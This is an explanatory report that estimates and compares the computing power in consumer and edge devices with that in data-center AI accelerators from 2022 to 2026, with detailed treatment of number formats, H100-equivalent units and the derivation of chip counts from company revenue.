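# How much computing power is in consumer and edge devices compared with data-center AI accelerators: estimates from 2022 to 2026

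## What is being counted and how an estimate is built

Computing power, or "compute", is the rate at which hardware can do arithmetic. Households and businesses own a large amount of it in gaming graphics cards, personal computers, phones, game consoles and cars with powerful computers in them. Data centers hold another large amount in AI accelerators, which are chips built or sold mainly for training and running AI models. Companies have been buying these chips in very large numbers since 2023. Comparing the two stocks helps show how concentrated the world's computing power has become, and how much of it lies outside the buildings that governments and researchers usually track.

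No statistical office measures either stock. The OECD, in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), reported that no country had sufficient data on its own AI computing capacity, let alone the world's. Its expert group found no standard definition of this capacity and no single unit for measuring it. In the group's preliminary survey, 27% of respondents measured their AI computing capacity, while 31% did not and had no tools for doing so. The same hardware can run AI one hour and weather models the next, so capacity "for AI" is hard to separate from other capacity. Counting peak arithmetic performance avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the chips are running.

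Official work since then has mostly measured other things. The OECD's *AI Compute* page counts cloud regions, the physical hubs from which large providers rent out hardware, but doesn't show how much computing power they contain. China publishes a national total, but it covers only part of the hardware. For general-purpose computing, the *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) from CAICT, a state think tank, counted only servers and left out PCs, mobile phones and other terminal devices. The remaining estimates are private, and all of them multiply device counts or sales figures by the makers' performance ratings.

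### Units

Computers store numbers with fractional parts as floating-point numbers, and one addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second. A TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s, and an exaFLOP/s, usually written EFLOPS, is 10^18 FLOP/s. Makers of phone, laptop and car chips tend to quote TOPS instead, which means trillions of operations per second, usually on 8-bit whole numbers. EOPS means 10^18 operations of any kind per second.

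A rating means little without its number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 and INT8 use 8 (INT8 for whole numbers only). Fewer bits give less precision and a higher peak rate. The peak rate also depends on the type of circuit. Many chips now contain matrix units, which only multiply grids of numbers, the main operation in AI work, and do it many times faster than the chip's general arithmetic units. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, calls its version a tensor core. In phones and laptops, the block that runs neural networks is called a neural processing unit, or NPU.

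Lockwood shows how a peak rate is calculated, using Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in late 2022. Each of the chip's 528 tensor cores does 512 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, and each step counts as two operations, which makes 1,024 operations per core per cycle. At 1.83 billion cycles a second, the tensor cores together reach 989 TFLOP/s in BF16. The chip's general arithmetic units reach 66.9 TFLOP/s in FP32, about a fifteenth as much. Both figures are correct, but comparing one chip's tensor-core rate with another chip's general rate gives a result that is wrong by a factor of roughly 15.

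Nvidia quotes a further doubling of the rate for sparse matrices, in which two of every four values are zero and the chip can skip them. Lockwood points out that the chip does no more arithmetic in this case, and the dense rate, for ordinary matrices, is the safer basis for comparison. Peak figures also depend on the assumed clock speed. For the peak figure that accompanies a standard supercomputer test, Nvidia used to assume 1,305 MHz for the A100, the H100's predecessor, while the computer maker HPE/Cray assumed 1,095 MHz, although the chip could reach 1,410 MHz.

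Official Chinese figures show how much an estimate can depend on these details. The state newspaper Global Times, in *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025), reported 90 EFLOPS of "intelligent" computing power (roughly, AI hardware) for the end of 2024. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites a conference figure of 788 EFLOPS in FP16 for June 2025. Growth of 40% a year cannot account for that increase in six months. The two figures probably use different number formats, though they may also cover different machines.

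Totals in EFLOPS are hard to picture, so many estimates use the H100 as a unit. One H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the peak computing rate of one H100 in a stated number format. In *AI Chip Sales*, the research group Epoch AI uses dense 8-bit operations because, it says, 8-bit formats are now common both for running models and for training them at the major labs. It divides each chip's 8-bit peak by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 accelerator has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e.

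Halving the number of bits usually doubles peak throughput, so the H100 peaks at close to 2,000 TOPS in 8-bit formats. A million H100e is therefore about 2,000 EOPS. Policymakers also use this unit. The European Commission's planned AI "gigafactories" would each host at least 100,000 H100 equivalents, according to the think tank interface. Using 8-bit performance makes little difference when comparing data-center chips with each other, but it matters a good deal when the comparison includes older gaming cards and phones.

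### Two ways to reach a total

A bottom-up estimate starts from devices:

total = sum over device classes and years of sale of (units shipped in the year × share still in use × peak rate per device)

In a hypothetical country, people buy 10 million graphics cards a year for three years, and each year's card is twice as fast as the last.

| Year of sale | Cards shipped | Share still in use | Peak rate per card | Contribution |
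|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 60% | 10 TFLOP/s | 60 EFLOPS |
| 2 | 10 million | 80% | 20 TFLOP/s | 160 EFLOPS |
| 3 | 10 million | 100% | 40 TFLOP/s | 400 EFLOPS |

The cards come to 620 EFLOPS. If the country also has 100 million phones in use at 1 TFLOPS each, the phones add 100 EFLOPS, for a total of 720 EFLOPS.

Shipments are the devices that makers sell in a period, here 10 million cards a year. The installed base is the set of devices in use at a given date, here 24 million cards. Counting all 30 million cards ever shipped as if they were all still in use, and giving each the newest rating, would yield 1,200 EFLOPS, almost double the true figure. Counting only the latest year's shipments would yield 400 EFLOPS, about a third too low.

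The share still in use is usually the weakest input, because hardly anyone records when a device is put away or thrown out. This matters less when the computing power sold each year is growing quickly. In the example, dropping every card from year 1 lowers the cards' total by only a tenth, but it would lower it by a quarter if all three years' cards had the same rating. Data-center accelerators resemble the fast-growing case. When the computing power sold doubles each year, the last two years' sales make up three quarters of all the computing power ever sold. Epoch AI relies on this when it leaves retired chips in its cumulative totals. Leaving retired devices in the total is much less safe for phones or PCs if their sales are flat, since assuming a life of six years instead of three can then nearly double the number of devices counted.

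A top-down estimate starts from money:

total = sum over years of (money spent on chips × FLOP/s per dollar × share still in use)

Suppose each card in the example costs $1,000. Buyers then spend $10 billion a year, and a dollar buys 10 billion FLOP/s in year 1, 20 billion in year 2 and 40 billion in year 3. Year 1 contributes 10^10 dollars × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar × 0.6, or 60 EFLOPS, as before. The other years also match, so the total is again 620 EFLOPS. The two methods agree because spending is units times price and FLOP/s per dollar is the peak rate divided by price, so the price cancels out. When a bottom-up and a top-down estimate disagree, at least one input is wrong or the two cover different devices.

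In practice, the dollar figure often includes spending on things other than processors. If $2 billion of that $10 billion went on cables and software, the estimate would be 25% too high. The research group AI Impacts made a top-down estimate for the world's graphics processors (GPUs) in *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), but had to rely on market reports whose methods were behind a paywall. It called its assumptions about chip lifetimes highly speculative.

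The performance factor can also introduce error. AI Impacts took FLOP/s per dollar from a trendline through a dataset of GPU models, which does not necessarily reflect which models sold well. Epoch AI instead divides the total performance of the accelerators sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, so popular chips count for more. This factor is better, but it requires sales estimates for each model, and with those one could simply count the chips instead.

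Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia and AMD chips from revenue. It splits each company's reported revenue among chip models, divides each share by the model's estimated price to get units, and then applies each model's performance rating.

Every total that follows is a sum of peak ratings, meaning what the hardware could do if all the chips ran at full speed at once. No one could actually get that much work out of the hardware.

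### Where the boundary runs

Nvidia's financial reports provide a ready-made boundary between data-center and edge hardware. In May 2026 Nvidia (2026) began to report only two markets. "Data Center" covers sales to cloud companies, AI firms and other enterprises, while "Edge Computing" covers PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots, cars and mobile network base stations. Our World in Data (2026) checked the eight quarters reported under both the old and new breakdowns and found that Edge Computing equals the sum of the old gaming, professional visualization and other non-data-center lines, so the series continues backwards without a break.

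Nvidia's revenue shares can't be read directly as shares of computing power, because the top-down formula also includes FLOP/s per dollar, which may differ between consumer and data-center chips. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia earned $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue from data centers, leaving 7% for everything else. Epoch AI uses a similar revenue share, close to 90% for data centers in recent years, to argue that Nvidia's other chips are a much smaller category. That is right for revenue, but not necessarily for computing power. If gaming cards delivered five times as much computing power per dollar (an invented figure), the 7% of revenue would correspond to more than a quarter of the total. Revenue in one quarter also covers only new sales, while the installed base includes cards from years when gaming was a far larger part of Nvidia's business.

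Several kinds of hardware are hard to classify as either consumer and edge devices or data-center accelerators. The simplest rule is to sort chips by what the maker sold them as, since sales figures are available but data on where the chips are mostly isn't.

Gaming cards in server rooms are the clearest example. The driver licence for Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards states that the software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment", but some firms rent out such cards from servers. In *GeForce Software Licence*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, the founder of a would-be competitor names two of these firms, asks whether this is allowed, and is told that it breaches the licence, except for blockchain work. Nobody publishes a count of these cards, so sorting by product, which puts them on the consumer side, overstates what households own by an unknown amount. Cloud gaming raises the same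 difficulty. According to PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI, it no longer sees gaming GPUs*, Edge Computing revenue includes GeForce Now, which streams games from Nvidia's servers.

This report groups workstation cards, which engineers and film studios use, with consumer and edge devices, as Nvidia does in its accounts. Some closely related cards count as data-center hardware, such as the RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell Server Edition, which Nvidia lists among its data-center products.

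Ordinary server processors (CPUs) count toward neither side, because they sit in data centers but are not AI accelerators. Adding them would turn the comparison into one between consumer devices and all servers. The Chinese totals do include them. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) lists 19.6 million general-purpose servers shipped over six years, against 500,000 AI servers. Company accounts can also mix the two. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics chips, reports server CPUs and AI accelerators together as data-center revenue, which was $12.6 billion in 2024. Epoch AI attributes only about $5 billion of that to accelerators, so a top-down estimate using the whole figure would overstate AMD's accelerators by a factor of about 2.5.

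Integrated graphics, the graphics circuitry inside the main processor of many laptops and phones, is clearly consumer hardware, but it is hard to count exactly once. It has no separate price, so a money-based estimate may leave it out or include the price of the whole processor. AI Impacts had to infer that its market data included integrated graphics, and noted that its total might be far too low if the data did not. A bottom-up estimate can avoid this problem by counting the circuitry as part of the laptop or phone that contains it.

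Some accelerators have been delivered to buyers but not yet switched on. Epoch AI tries to count chips once they are delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are running. If the total delivered doubles every year and each chip waits three months for power and cabling, the running capacity is about 16% below the delivered capacity. Graphics cards on shop shelves are the consumer equivalent, though a wait of the same length makes less difference if the consumer stock grows more slowly.

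## How the choice of number format changes the ratio

One H100 equals 0.8, 3 or 6 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards, depending on which of their peak rates one compares. The RTX 4090 was Nvidia's fastest gaming card from 2022 until early 2025. All three ratios follow from Nvidia's own ratings. The totals for consumer and data-center hardware are sums of such ratings, so the choice of format can change the ratio between them several-fold, even for the same number of devices.

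### Why one chip has several peak rates

The general arithmetic units in a GPU draw game graphics, simulate physics and run most other code. Each does one multiply-and-add per clock cycle. Matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, do far more arithmetic per instruction because they reuse each number many times. According to Nvidia's architecture papers, the H100 has 16,896 general cores and 528 tensor cores, and the RTX 4090 has almost as many, with 16,384 and 512. The 4090 runs at a higher clock speed, so it is slightly faster in ordinary FP32. The H100's advantage comes from its much larger tensor cores, which each do 1,024 16-bit operations per cycle, while the 4090's published rates imply at most 256 per core.

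The number of bits affects speed because a circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers is far smaller than one that multiplies 32-bit numbers, so designers can fit more of the smaller circuits on a chip. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the rate of tensor cores, but the speedup for general-purpose units varies by chip. These units are no faster in FP16 than in FP32 on the 4090, but they are twice as fast on the H100 and four times as fast on the A100.

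The speed of gaming cards also depends on how many bits their tensor cores use for sums. To multiply two matrices, a tensor core multiplies pairs of numbers and adds each product to a running sum. The sum can have 32 bits even when the inputs have 16, which preserves precision. In FP16, 2,048 plus 1 rounds to 2,048 because the format can't represent 2,049, so a long sum in 16 bits can stop growing. Using 32-bit sums doesn't slow the A100 or H100, but it halves the speed of Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards. The 4090 reaches 330 TFLOPS in FP16 with 16-bit sums and 165 with 32-bit sums. For BF16, Nvidia lists only the slower rate.

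This limit appears to be a product decision, since the chip can run faster. Nvidia used the same chip design, with 336 tensor cores, in the RTX 3090 Ti gaming card and the A40 professional and server card. Nvidia rates the A40 at 150 TFLOPS in BF16 and the 3090 Ti at only 80, although the gaming card is slightly faster in FP32.

Sparse ratings, which Nvidia introduced with the A100, add another factor of two. Recent gaming cards have them too, so the ratio stays the same if both rates are sparse, but mixing sparse and dense rates doubles or halves it. Nvidia's product page for the H100 lists only sparse tensor-core rates for AI formats, marked with an asterisk: 1,979 TFLOPS in BF16 and 3,958 at 8 bits. A footnote in Nvidia's datasheet gives the dense rates as half of these. The H100's sparse 16-bit rate and dense 8-bit rate are therefore both 1,979 TFLOPS, so anyone who copies that figure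 without its label can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The term "single precision" is also ambiguous. It usually means FP32, but the same product page lists the H100 at 67 TFLOPS in FP32 and at "one petaflop" (1,000 TFLOPS) for single-precision matrix multiplication. The larger figure is the sparse rate in TF32, a format in which the tensor cores accept 32-bit numbers but drop some of their digits before multiplying.

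### Three chips compared

The table gives dense peak rates in trillions of operations per second. The H100 listed is the SXM version, the fastest one. The PCIe version, which fits an ordinary server slot, is about a quarter slower.

| Format and circuit | H100 | A100 | RTX 4090 | RTX 4090s per H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, general units | 67 | 19.5 | 82.6 | 0.8 |
| FP16, general units | 134 | 78 | 82.6 | 1.6 |
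| TF32, tensor cores | 495 | 156 | 82.6 | 6.0 |
| FP16, tensor cores, 16-bit sums | 989 | 312 | 330 | 3.0 |
| FP16 or BF16, tensor cores, 32-bit sums | 989 | 312 | 165 | 6.0 |
| INT8, tensor cores | 1,979 | 624 | 661 | 3.0 |
| FP8, tensor cores, 16-bit sums | 1,979 | none | 661 | 3.0 |
| FP8, tensor cores, 32-bit sums | 1,979 | none | 330 | 6.0 |

The A100 figures match Nvidia's datasheet, and the H100's FP16 rate on general units comes from Lockwood. Nvidia has published two figures for the 4090's last row, FP8 with 32-bit sums. Its 2022 paper on that generation of cards gives 661 TFLOPS, while its paper on the next generation gives 330. The lower figure fits the half-speed pattern in the other formats, so it is probably correct.

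The ratio changes by a factor of more than seven between the first row and the sixfold rows. It changes even more for the A100. One 4090 equals about four A100s in FP32, roughly one in INT8 and about half of one in BF16.

The choice of number format can decide whether consumer devices or data centers have the larger total. If households owned 10 million RTX 4090s and data centers held 2 million H100s (both numbers are invented), the RTX 4090s would have 86% of the combined computing power in FP32, 63% in INT8 and 45% in BF16.

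Using a different format for each chip distorts the ratio more than using one poorly chosen format for both. Dividing the H100's dense 8-bit rate by the 4090's FP32 rate gives 24 cards per H100, and using the H100's sparse 8-bit rate gives 48.

### The format behind H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's documentation defines an H100-equivalent (H100e) in dense 8-bit operations, and its published chip table is consistent with that definition. The table lists 147,645 A100s from early 2022 as 46,554 H100e, or 0.315 each. This matches the ratio of the two chips' 8-bit rates (624/1,979), but it also matches the ratio of their 16-bit rates (312/989), so the A100 figures alone can't show which format Epoch used.

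Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds to convert chips to H100 equivalents (H100e), as its figures for Google's TPU v4 show. It counts 66,457 of these chips as 9,234 H100e, or 0.139 each. Google rates the TPU v4 at 275 trillion operations per second in both BF16 and INT8, and dividing that by the H100's 8-bit rate of 1,979 trillion gives 0.139. Dividing by the H100's 16-bit rate would give 0.278.

The TPU v4 runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so its value in H100e is half as large when measured at 8 bits. For such chips, Epoch AI uses the highest rating at 8 bits "or greater", which is their 16-bit rate. The next table shows each chip's value in H100e under each choice. The 16-bit column uses the H100's dense rate of 989 TFLOPS.

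| Chip | H100e at 8 bits | H100e at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Google TPU v4 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Google TPU v5e | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| AMD MI250X | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (32-bit sums at 16 bits) | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Google's TPU v4 is faster than its v5e at 16 bits but slower at 8 bits. The words "or greater" matter for the V100, Nvidia's data-center chip before the A100. The hardware site Wccftech lists it at 125 TFLOPS in FP16 and only 62 TOPS in INT8, so a strict 8-bit rule would reduce its rating to 0.03 H100e. Epoch's Nvidia data start in 2022 and leave out the V100, but an estimate covering earlier years would have to include it.

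Published ratings are also less complete for Chinese chips. Epoch AI found no 8-bit rating for Huawei's Ascend 910C, so it assumed the rating was twice the chip's 16-bit rate. If that chip has no faster 8-bit mode, its H100e value should be half as large.

The choice of number format had little effect on data-center totals by early 2024. With Epoch AI's unit counts, switching to 16 bits would raise the total for the first quarter of 2023 by about 15%, because Google was still buying the TPU v4. A year later, the main chip of this kind left in the data was the MI250X, which made up less than 1% of the quarter's total. But the values of the RTX 3090, RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 gaming cards all halve when the unit changes from 8 bits to 16 bits with 32-bit sums.

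Related datasets don't always use the same format. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study whose data went to Epoch AI's data hub, measures performance at 16 bits. Dividing its figures by the H100's 8-bit rate would give half the correct number of H100e.

Epoch AI also uses bit-operations per second, which is a chip's operation rate multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H100 scores about 15,800 trillion in either 16-bit or 8-bit formats, since its rate doubles when the bits halve. The TPU v4 scores 4,400 trillion at 16 bits, or 0.28 of an H100, so this unit removes the penalty for lacking a faster 8-bit mode. The choice of format still matters for gaming cards, since a 4090 scores about 2,640 trillion in BF16 and 5,280 trillion in INT8.

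### Why FP32 favors consumer devices

The H100 performs 30 times as many operations per second in 8-bit formats on its matrix units as in FP32 on its general units. The multiple is 32 for the A100 and 8 for the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090. An FP32 comparison leaves out the matrix units that make data-center chips fast at AI, but it counts nearly all the computing power of a device that has no matrix units.

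The effect is largest for those simpler devices. A device that peaks at 10 TFLOPS in FP32 and runs no faster in shorter formats equals 0.15 H100 in FP32, 0.01 at 16 bits and 0.005 at 8 bits. A hundred million of them would equal 15 million H100s in FP32 and half a million at 8 bits.

AI work runs mostly on matrix units, so an FP32 ratio is a poor guide to how AI computing power divides between households and data centers. FP32 is still a reasonable basis for comparing hardware for games and many simulations, which need general arithmetic. An H100 has no great advantage over a gaming card in that kind of work. FP32 ratings are also easier to find for old or cheap devices, which may be why some comparisons of phones with data-center chips use them, including one from Zhejiang University.

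### Why TOPS and TFLOPS don't add up

Phone and laptop makers often publish a TOPS figure for the NPU, and the GPU may have a separate FP32 rating. The sum of the two is meaningless. Suppose a phone has a GPU with 2 TFLOPS in FP32 and an NPU with 40 TOPS in INT8. The GPU equals 0.03 of an H100 in FP32, and the NPU equals 0.02 of one in INT8. Adding the two ratings gives 42, and dividing that by the H100's FP32 rate gives 0.63 of an H100, more than 20 times either correct figure.

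The INT8 ratings of two separate circuits can be added to give a nominal total, though a phone may lack the power and cooling to run both at full speed. Adding them first requires checking that both are dense INT8 ratings, because "TOPS" alone doesn't specify the number format or whether the rate is sparse.

Nvidia's product page for the GeForce RTX 5090 advertises 3,352 "AI TOPS". According to Nvidia's architecture paper, that figure is the card's sparse rate in FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. Its dense 8-bit rate is 838, a quarter as much, and its FP32 rate is 105. Comparing the advertised figure with the H100's dense 8-bit rate would make one 5090 equivalent to 1.7 H100s, whereas comparing the dense 8-bit rates of both gives 0.42.

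The same problem affects comparisons between generations of gaming cards. The 5090's advertised rate, which is for FP4, is 2.5 times the 1,321 TFLOPS that Nvidia promoted for the 4090 in FP8. The gain in FP8 is 27%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*. Adding up the advertised TOPS of each year's cards would therefore show consumer computing power growing much faster than it did in any single format.

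### What 4-bit ratings would change

Four bits can represent only 16 values, but with suitable scaling that is enough for some AI work, and recent chips have circuits for four-bit arithmetic. According to Nvidia's slides for the 2025 Hot Chips conference, running the image-generating model FLUX.1-dev in the four-bit format FP4 on an RTX 5090 more than doubles its speed and halves the memory it needs, with comparable quality. The RTX 5090's dense FP4 rate is 1,676 TFLOPS, twice its dense 8-bit rate.

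The H100 has no published 4-bit rate, so a 4-bit total would use its 8-bit figure, and the newest chips would rise relative to it. The think tank IFP likewise found that the Blackwell generation's lead over the H100's generation grows when FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, is counted. Some older chips would also rise if the total included INT4, a 4-bit integer format. The A100 and the 4090 both support INT4, with dense rates of 1,248 and 1,321 TOPS. Counting it would double the A100 from 0.32 to 0.63 H100e and the 4090 from 0.33 to 0.67, while counting only floating-point formats would leave both unchanged.

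Measuring in FP4 would probably shift the ratio toward data centers. Only recent chips gain from it, and data-center buyers have bought far more computing power in recent years than in earlier ones, while many households still use cards from before the 5090's generation. Performance at 8 bits is still a common measure of capacity, and Epoch AI used it for its growth estimates in November 2026.

### Converting the totals

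The following sections give totals for dense 16-bit and 8-bit operations wherever the sources allow. One H100 equivalent (H100e) is 989 TFLOPS at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. For GeForce cards, the 16-bit figure is the rate with 32-bit sums, which is the only rate Nvidia gives for BF16. Using 16-bit sums would double that figure. For chips without a faster 8-bit mode, the 8-bit totals use the 16-bit rate, as in Epoch AI's data.

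Sparse ratings count at half their published value. If a maker publishes only a sparse 4-bit rating, dividing it by four gives a reasonable estimate of the dense 8-bit rate for cards like the 5090, but the ratio between formats may differ on other chips.

If a total is available only in FP32, this report leaves it in FP32 and labels it as such. Converting it to 8-bit would require knowing which devices it includes, because the ratio of 8-bit to FP32 throughput ranges from 1 for a device with no faster format to about 30 for an H100.

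## Accelerators installed in data centers

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI accelerators with the combined peak computing power of about 20 million H100s. By the middle of 2026, the total was probably near 33 million. Both figures are based on Epoch AI's database of chip sales, so their accuracy depends on how well Epoch AI estimates chip numbers from company accounts. The Nvidia estimates matter most, since Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the total.

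### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia rarely says how many chips it sells, but it reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI starts its estimate from the part of data-center revenue that Nvidia calls "compute", which covers GPUs, the CPUs and other server parts sold with them, and a little software and cloud rental. Nvidia reports most cables and switches separately, as networking. In the fiscal year to January 2025, compute made up $102.3 billion of Nvidia's $115.3 billion data-center revenue. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of compute revenue comes from hardware.

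The next step is to divide this revenue among chip models, mostly using remarks from Nvidia's earnings reports and calls. For example, Nvidia reported $11 billion in revenue from its Blackwell generation (the B200 and, later, the B300) in the quarter ending in January 2025. The next quarter, it said Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue. Most of the rest came from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H200, and the H20, a slower version for China.

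Epoch AI then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. Reported H100 prices range from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some are for the chip alone and others are for a share of a complete server. In one cost breakdown, a server with eight H100s cost 38% more than the eight chips. Other companies assemble most of these servers, so Nvidia's revenue per chip includes much less of this premium. For the H100, Epoch AI uses $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023 and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025. For Blackwell chips, which customers mostly buy in racks of 72, it uses $33,000 to $42,000 for the B200 and 10% to 20% more for the B300.

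The last step is to convert the chips to H100e. The figures below are for July to September 2025, the last complete quarter in a table that Epoch AI generated in January 2026.

| Chip | Spending | Price per chip | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $23.3 billion | $43,000 | 541,000 | 2.53 | 1,367,000 |
| B200 | $12.8 billion | $37,000 | 347,000 | 2.53 | 877,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $3.2 billion | $25,000 | 127,000 | 1.00 | 127,000 |
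| H20 | $0.2 billion | $12,000 | 17,000 | 0.15 | 3,000 |
| Total | $39.5 billion | | 1,032,000 | | 2,373,000 |

Nvidia's sales in those three months therefore added about 4,700 EOPS at 8 bits. The spending column is the number of chips times a typical price, so the rows will always agree with each other. Comparing the spending estimates with Nvidia's reported revenue is a slightly better test. The Nvidia rows for February to October 2025 add up to roughly $106 billion, and Nvidia reported $111 billion of compute revenue for those months. The difference is about the most that Epoch AI allows for software and cloud rental.

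Nvidia's fiscal quarters end in late January, April, July and October. Epoch AI converts them to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter. This shifts the sale dates of some chips by a few weeks but barely affects the running total.

Errors in the assumed prices and revenue split affect the estimate more. If the average B300 sold for 10% less than assumed, sales for the quarter would be about 60,000 chips higher, equivalent to 150,000 H100e. Attributing $1 billion of revenue to the B300 instead of the H100 would lower the estimated number of chips by about 17,000 but raise their total computing power by about 19,000 H100e, because the B300 offers more computing power per dollar. Epoch AI's 90% interval for B300s sold in the quarter is 461,000 to 638,000.

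### The check against Nvidia's disclosure

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a slide that put shipments through October, excluding China, at 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell GPUs. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package as separate GPUs, so the Blackwell figure equals 3 million chips in the usual sense.

| Generation | Nvidia | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
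|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, without versions for China | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |

The close match in the bottom row is partly luck, because the errors offset each other. The model undercounts Blackwell chips, which count for more in H100e, so its H100e total is about 7% low (10.7 million against 11.6 million). Rounding is unlikely to explain the Blackwell gap, because the model's 2.54 million chips contain 5.1 million pieces of silicon, which would round to 5 million rather than 6 million.

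Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set its Blackwell prices too high. Alternatively, Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper Blackwell variants than Epoch AI assumed. Those variants are less powerful, so the shortfall in computing power would then be smaller than 7%.

The Hopper revenue figures also differ. Huang put the revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 a chip, while Epoch AI's split gives $126 billion. Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's figures, which partly explains why the Hopper chip counts match closely. The Blackwell count is a more independent test, and a 15% difference is fairly good for an estimate based on revenue and press reports of prices. It seems plausible that the estimate of Nvidia's overall total is off by about 10%, but not by a factor of two.

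### Google, Amazon and the smaller makers

In the third quarter of 2025, Google accounted for about 20% of the computing power in Epoch AI's table, Amazon for 10%, AMD for 5% and Huawei for 3%. The evidence for these shares varies a lot by maker.

Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, which reports its AI chip revenue but not Google's share of it. Epoch AI estimated that TPUs brought Broadcom $7 billion to $7.5 billion in 2024. It started with Broadcom's $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue, kept the 65% to 70% that came from custom accelerators, and subtracted the roughly $1 billion that Meta said it had spent with Broadcom.

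Epoch AI then estimated the price of each TPU from the cost of its silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, plus a profit margin of around 60% for Broadcom. It estimated that a TPUv7 costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make and that Google pays about $12,000 for it. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean the same spending bought 50% more TPUv7s. The estimated split between TPU versions relies heavily on conversations with industry experts. There is no published count of TPUs to check these estimates against. Google is the second-largest maker in the data, so an error here would affect the total more than a similar one for AMD or Huawei.

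Such estimates can be far off, as they were for Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI first estimated total sales of Trainium2, the main model, at 2.5 million by the end of 2025, based partly on satellite images of two data centers that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. In February 2026, Amazon disclosed that just over 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI adopted that figure, but the January table still contains the old one, so the table's total for September 2025 is about half a million H100e too high.

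For 2024, Epoch AI separates AMD's accelerator revenue from its server CPU revenue using AMD's statement that the accelerators brought in over $5 billion. For 2025, it makes a rougher guess that accelerators made up 25% to 53% of AMD's data-center revenue, depending on the quarter.

Huawei's numbers come from outside analysts, who disagree. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 Ascend chips, while the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000. The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI adopted the figure of 800,000, equivalent to 530,000 H100e.

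Cambricon, a smaller Chinese maker, has the best-documented chip count after Nvidia's. It reported selling 117,436 chips in 2025 in its annual report, and Epoch AI excludes about 7,000 cheap chips meant for use outside data centers. At 0.26 H100 equivalents each, the remaining chips add only about 29,000 H100 equivalents.

An older note on Epoch AI's sales page describes the Amazon estimate as the least certain, but Amazon's disclosure has probably changed that. Huawei's count now looks the least certain relative to its size, but removing it would lower the 2025 total by only about 5%.

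### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI omits Nvidia's gaming cards, professional graphics cards and self-driving chips, which belong on the consumer and edge side of this comparison. Other omissions make the data-center figure too low:

- Nvidia chips sold before 2022
- Google's chips from before late 2022
- everything the other makers sold before 2024
- chips from Meta, Microsoft, Intel, Cerebras, Groq and others, which Epoch AI puts at probably less than 10% of the world's AI computing power

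Leaving out Nvidia's chips from before 2022 now makes little difference to the total. In an older Epoch AI series, the combined computing power of Nvidia's AI chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019. At that rate, the chips from before 2022 would equal a little over three quarters of what Nvidia and Google added in 2022, or about 220,000 H100e, which is about 1% of the total at the end of 2025.

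Epoch AI sets unit sales of the L40, a cheaper Nvidia data-center card, to zero but leaves its revenue in the total, which the model converts into H100s. One analyst forecast $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales for 2023. At the prices Epoch AI uses for that year, this revenue would add 65,000 to 100,000 H100s to the estimate that Nvidia never sold. That is up to a ninth of the H100s in the table for 2023, but well under 1% of today's total.

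The table is less reliable for measuring growth around the start of 2024, when AMD, Huawei and Amazon enter the data. The quarterly total jumps by 73%, from 534,000 to 925,000 H100e, compared with 30% for Nvidia and Google alone. Epoch AI estimates that the three added companies made up less than a tenth of production at that point, but they account for a quarter of the total in its table. One reason for the difference is that the table spreads Amazon's 2024 Trainium2 sales evenly over the year, although Amazon launched the chip only toward the end of it.

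### Totals from 2023 to 2026

The next table converts the totals using the H100's dense rates. This slightly understates the 16-bit figure in the earliest row, which includes older chips such as the TPU v4. Rows marked "sum" add up the quarters in Epoch AI's January 2026 table.

| Date | H100e | EOPS at 8 bits | EFLOPS at 16 bits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1.6 million | 3,100 | 1,600 | sold, sum |
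| End of 2024 | 6.9 million | 13,600 | 6,800 | sold, sum |
| Mid-2025 | 12.6 million | 25,000 | 12,500 | sold, sum |
| End of September 2025 | 16.5 million | 32,700 | 16,400 | sold, sum |
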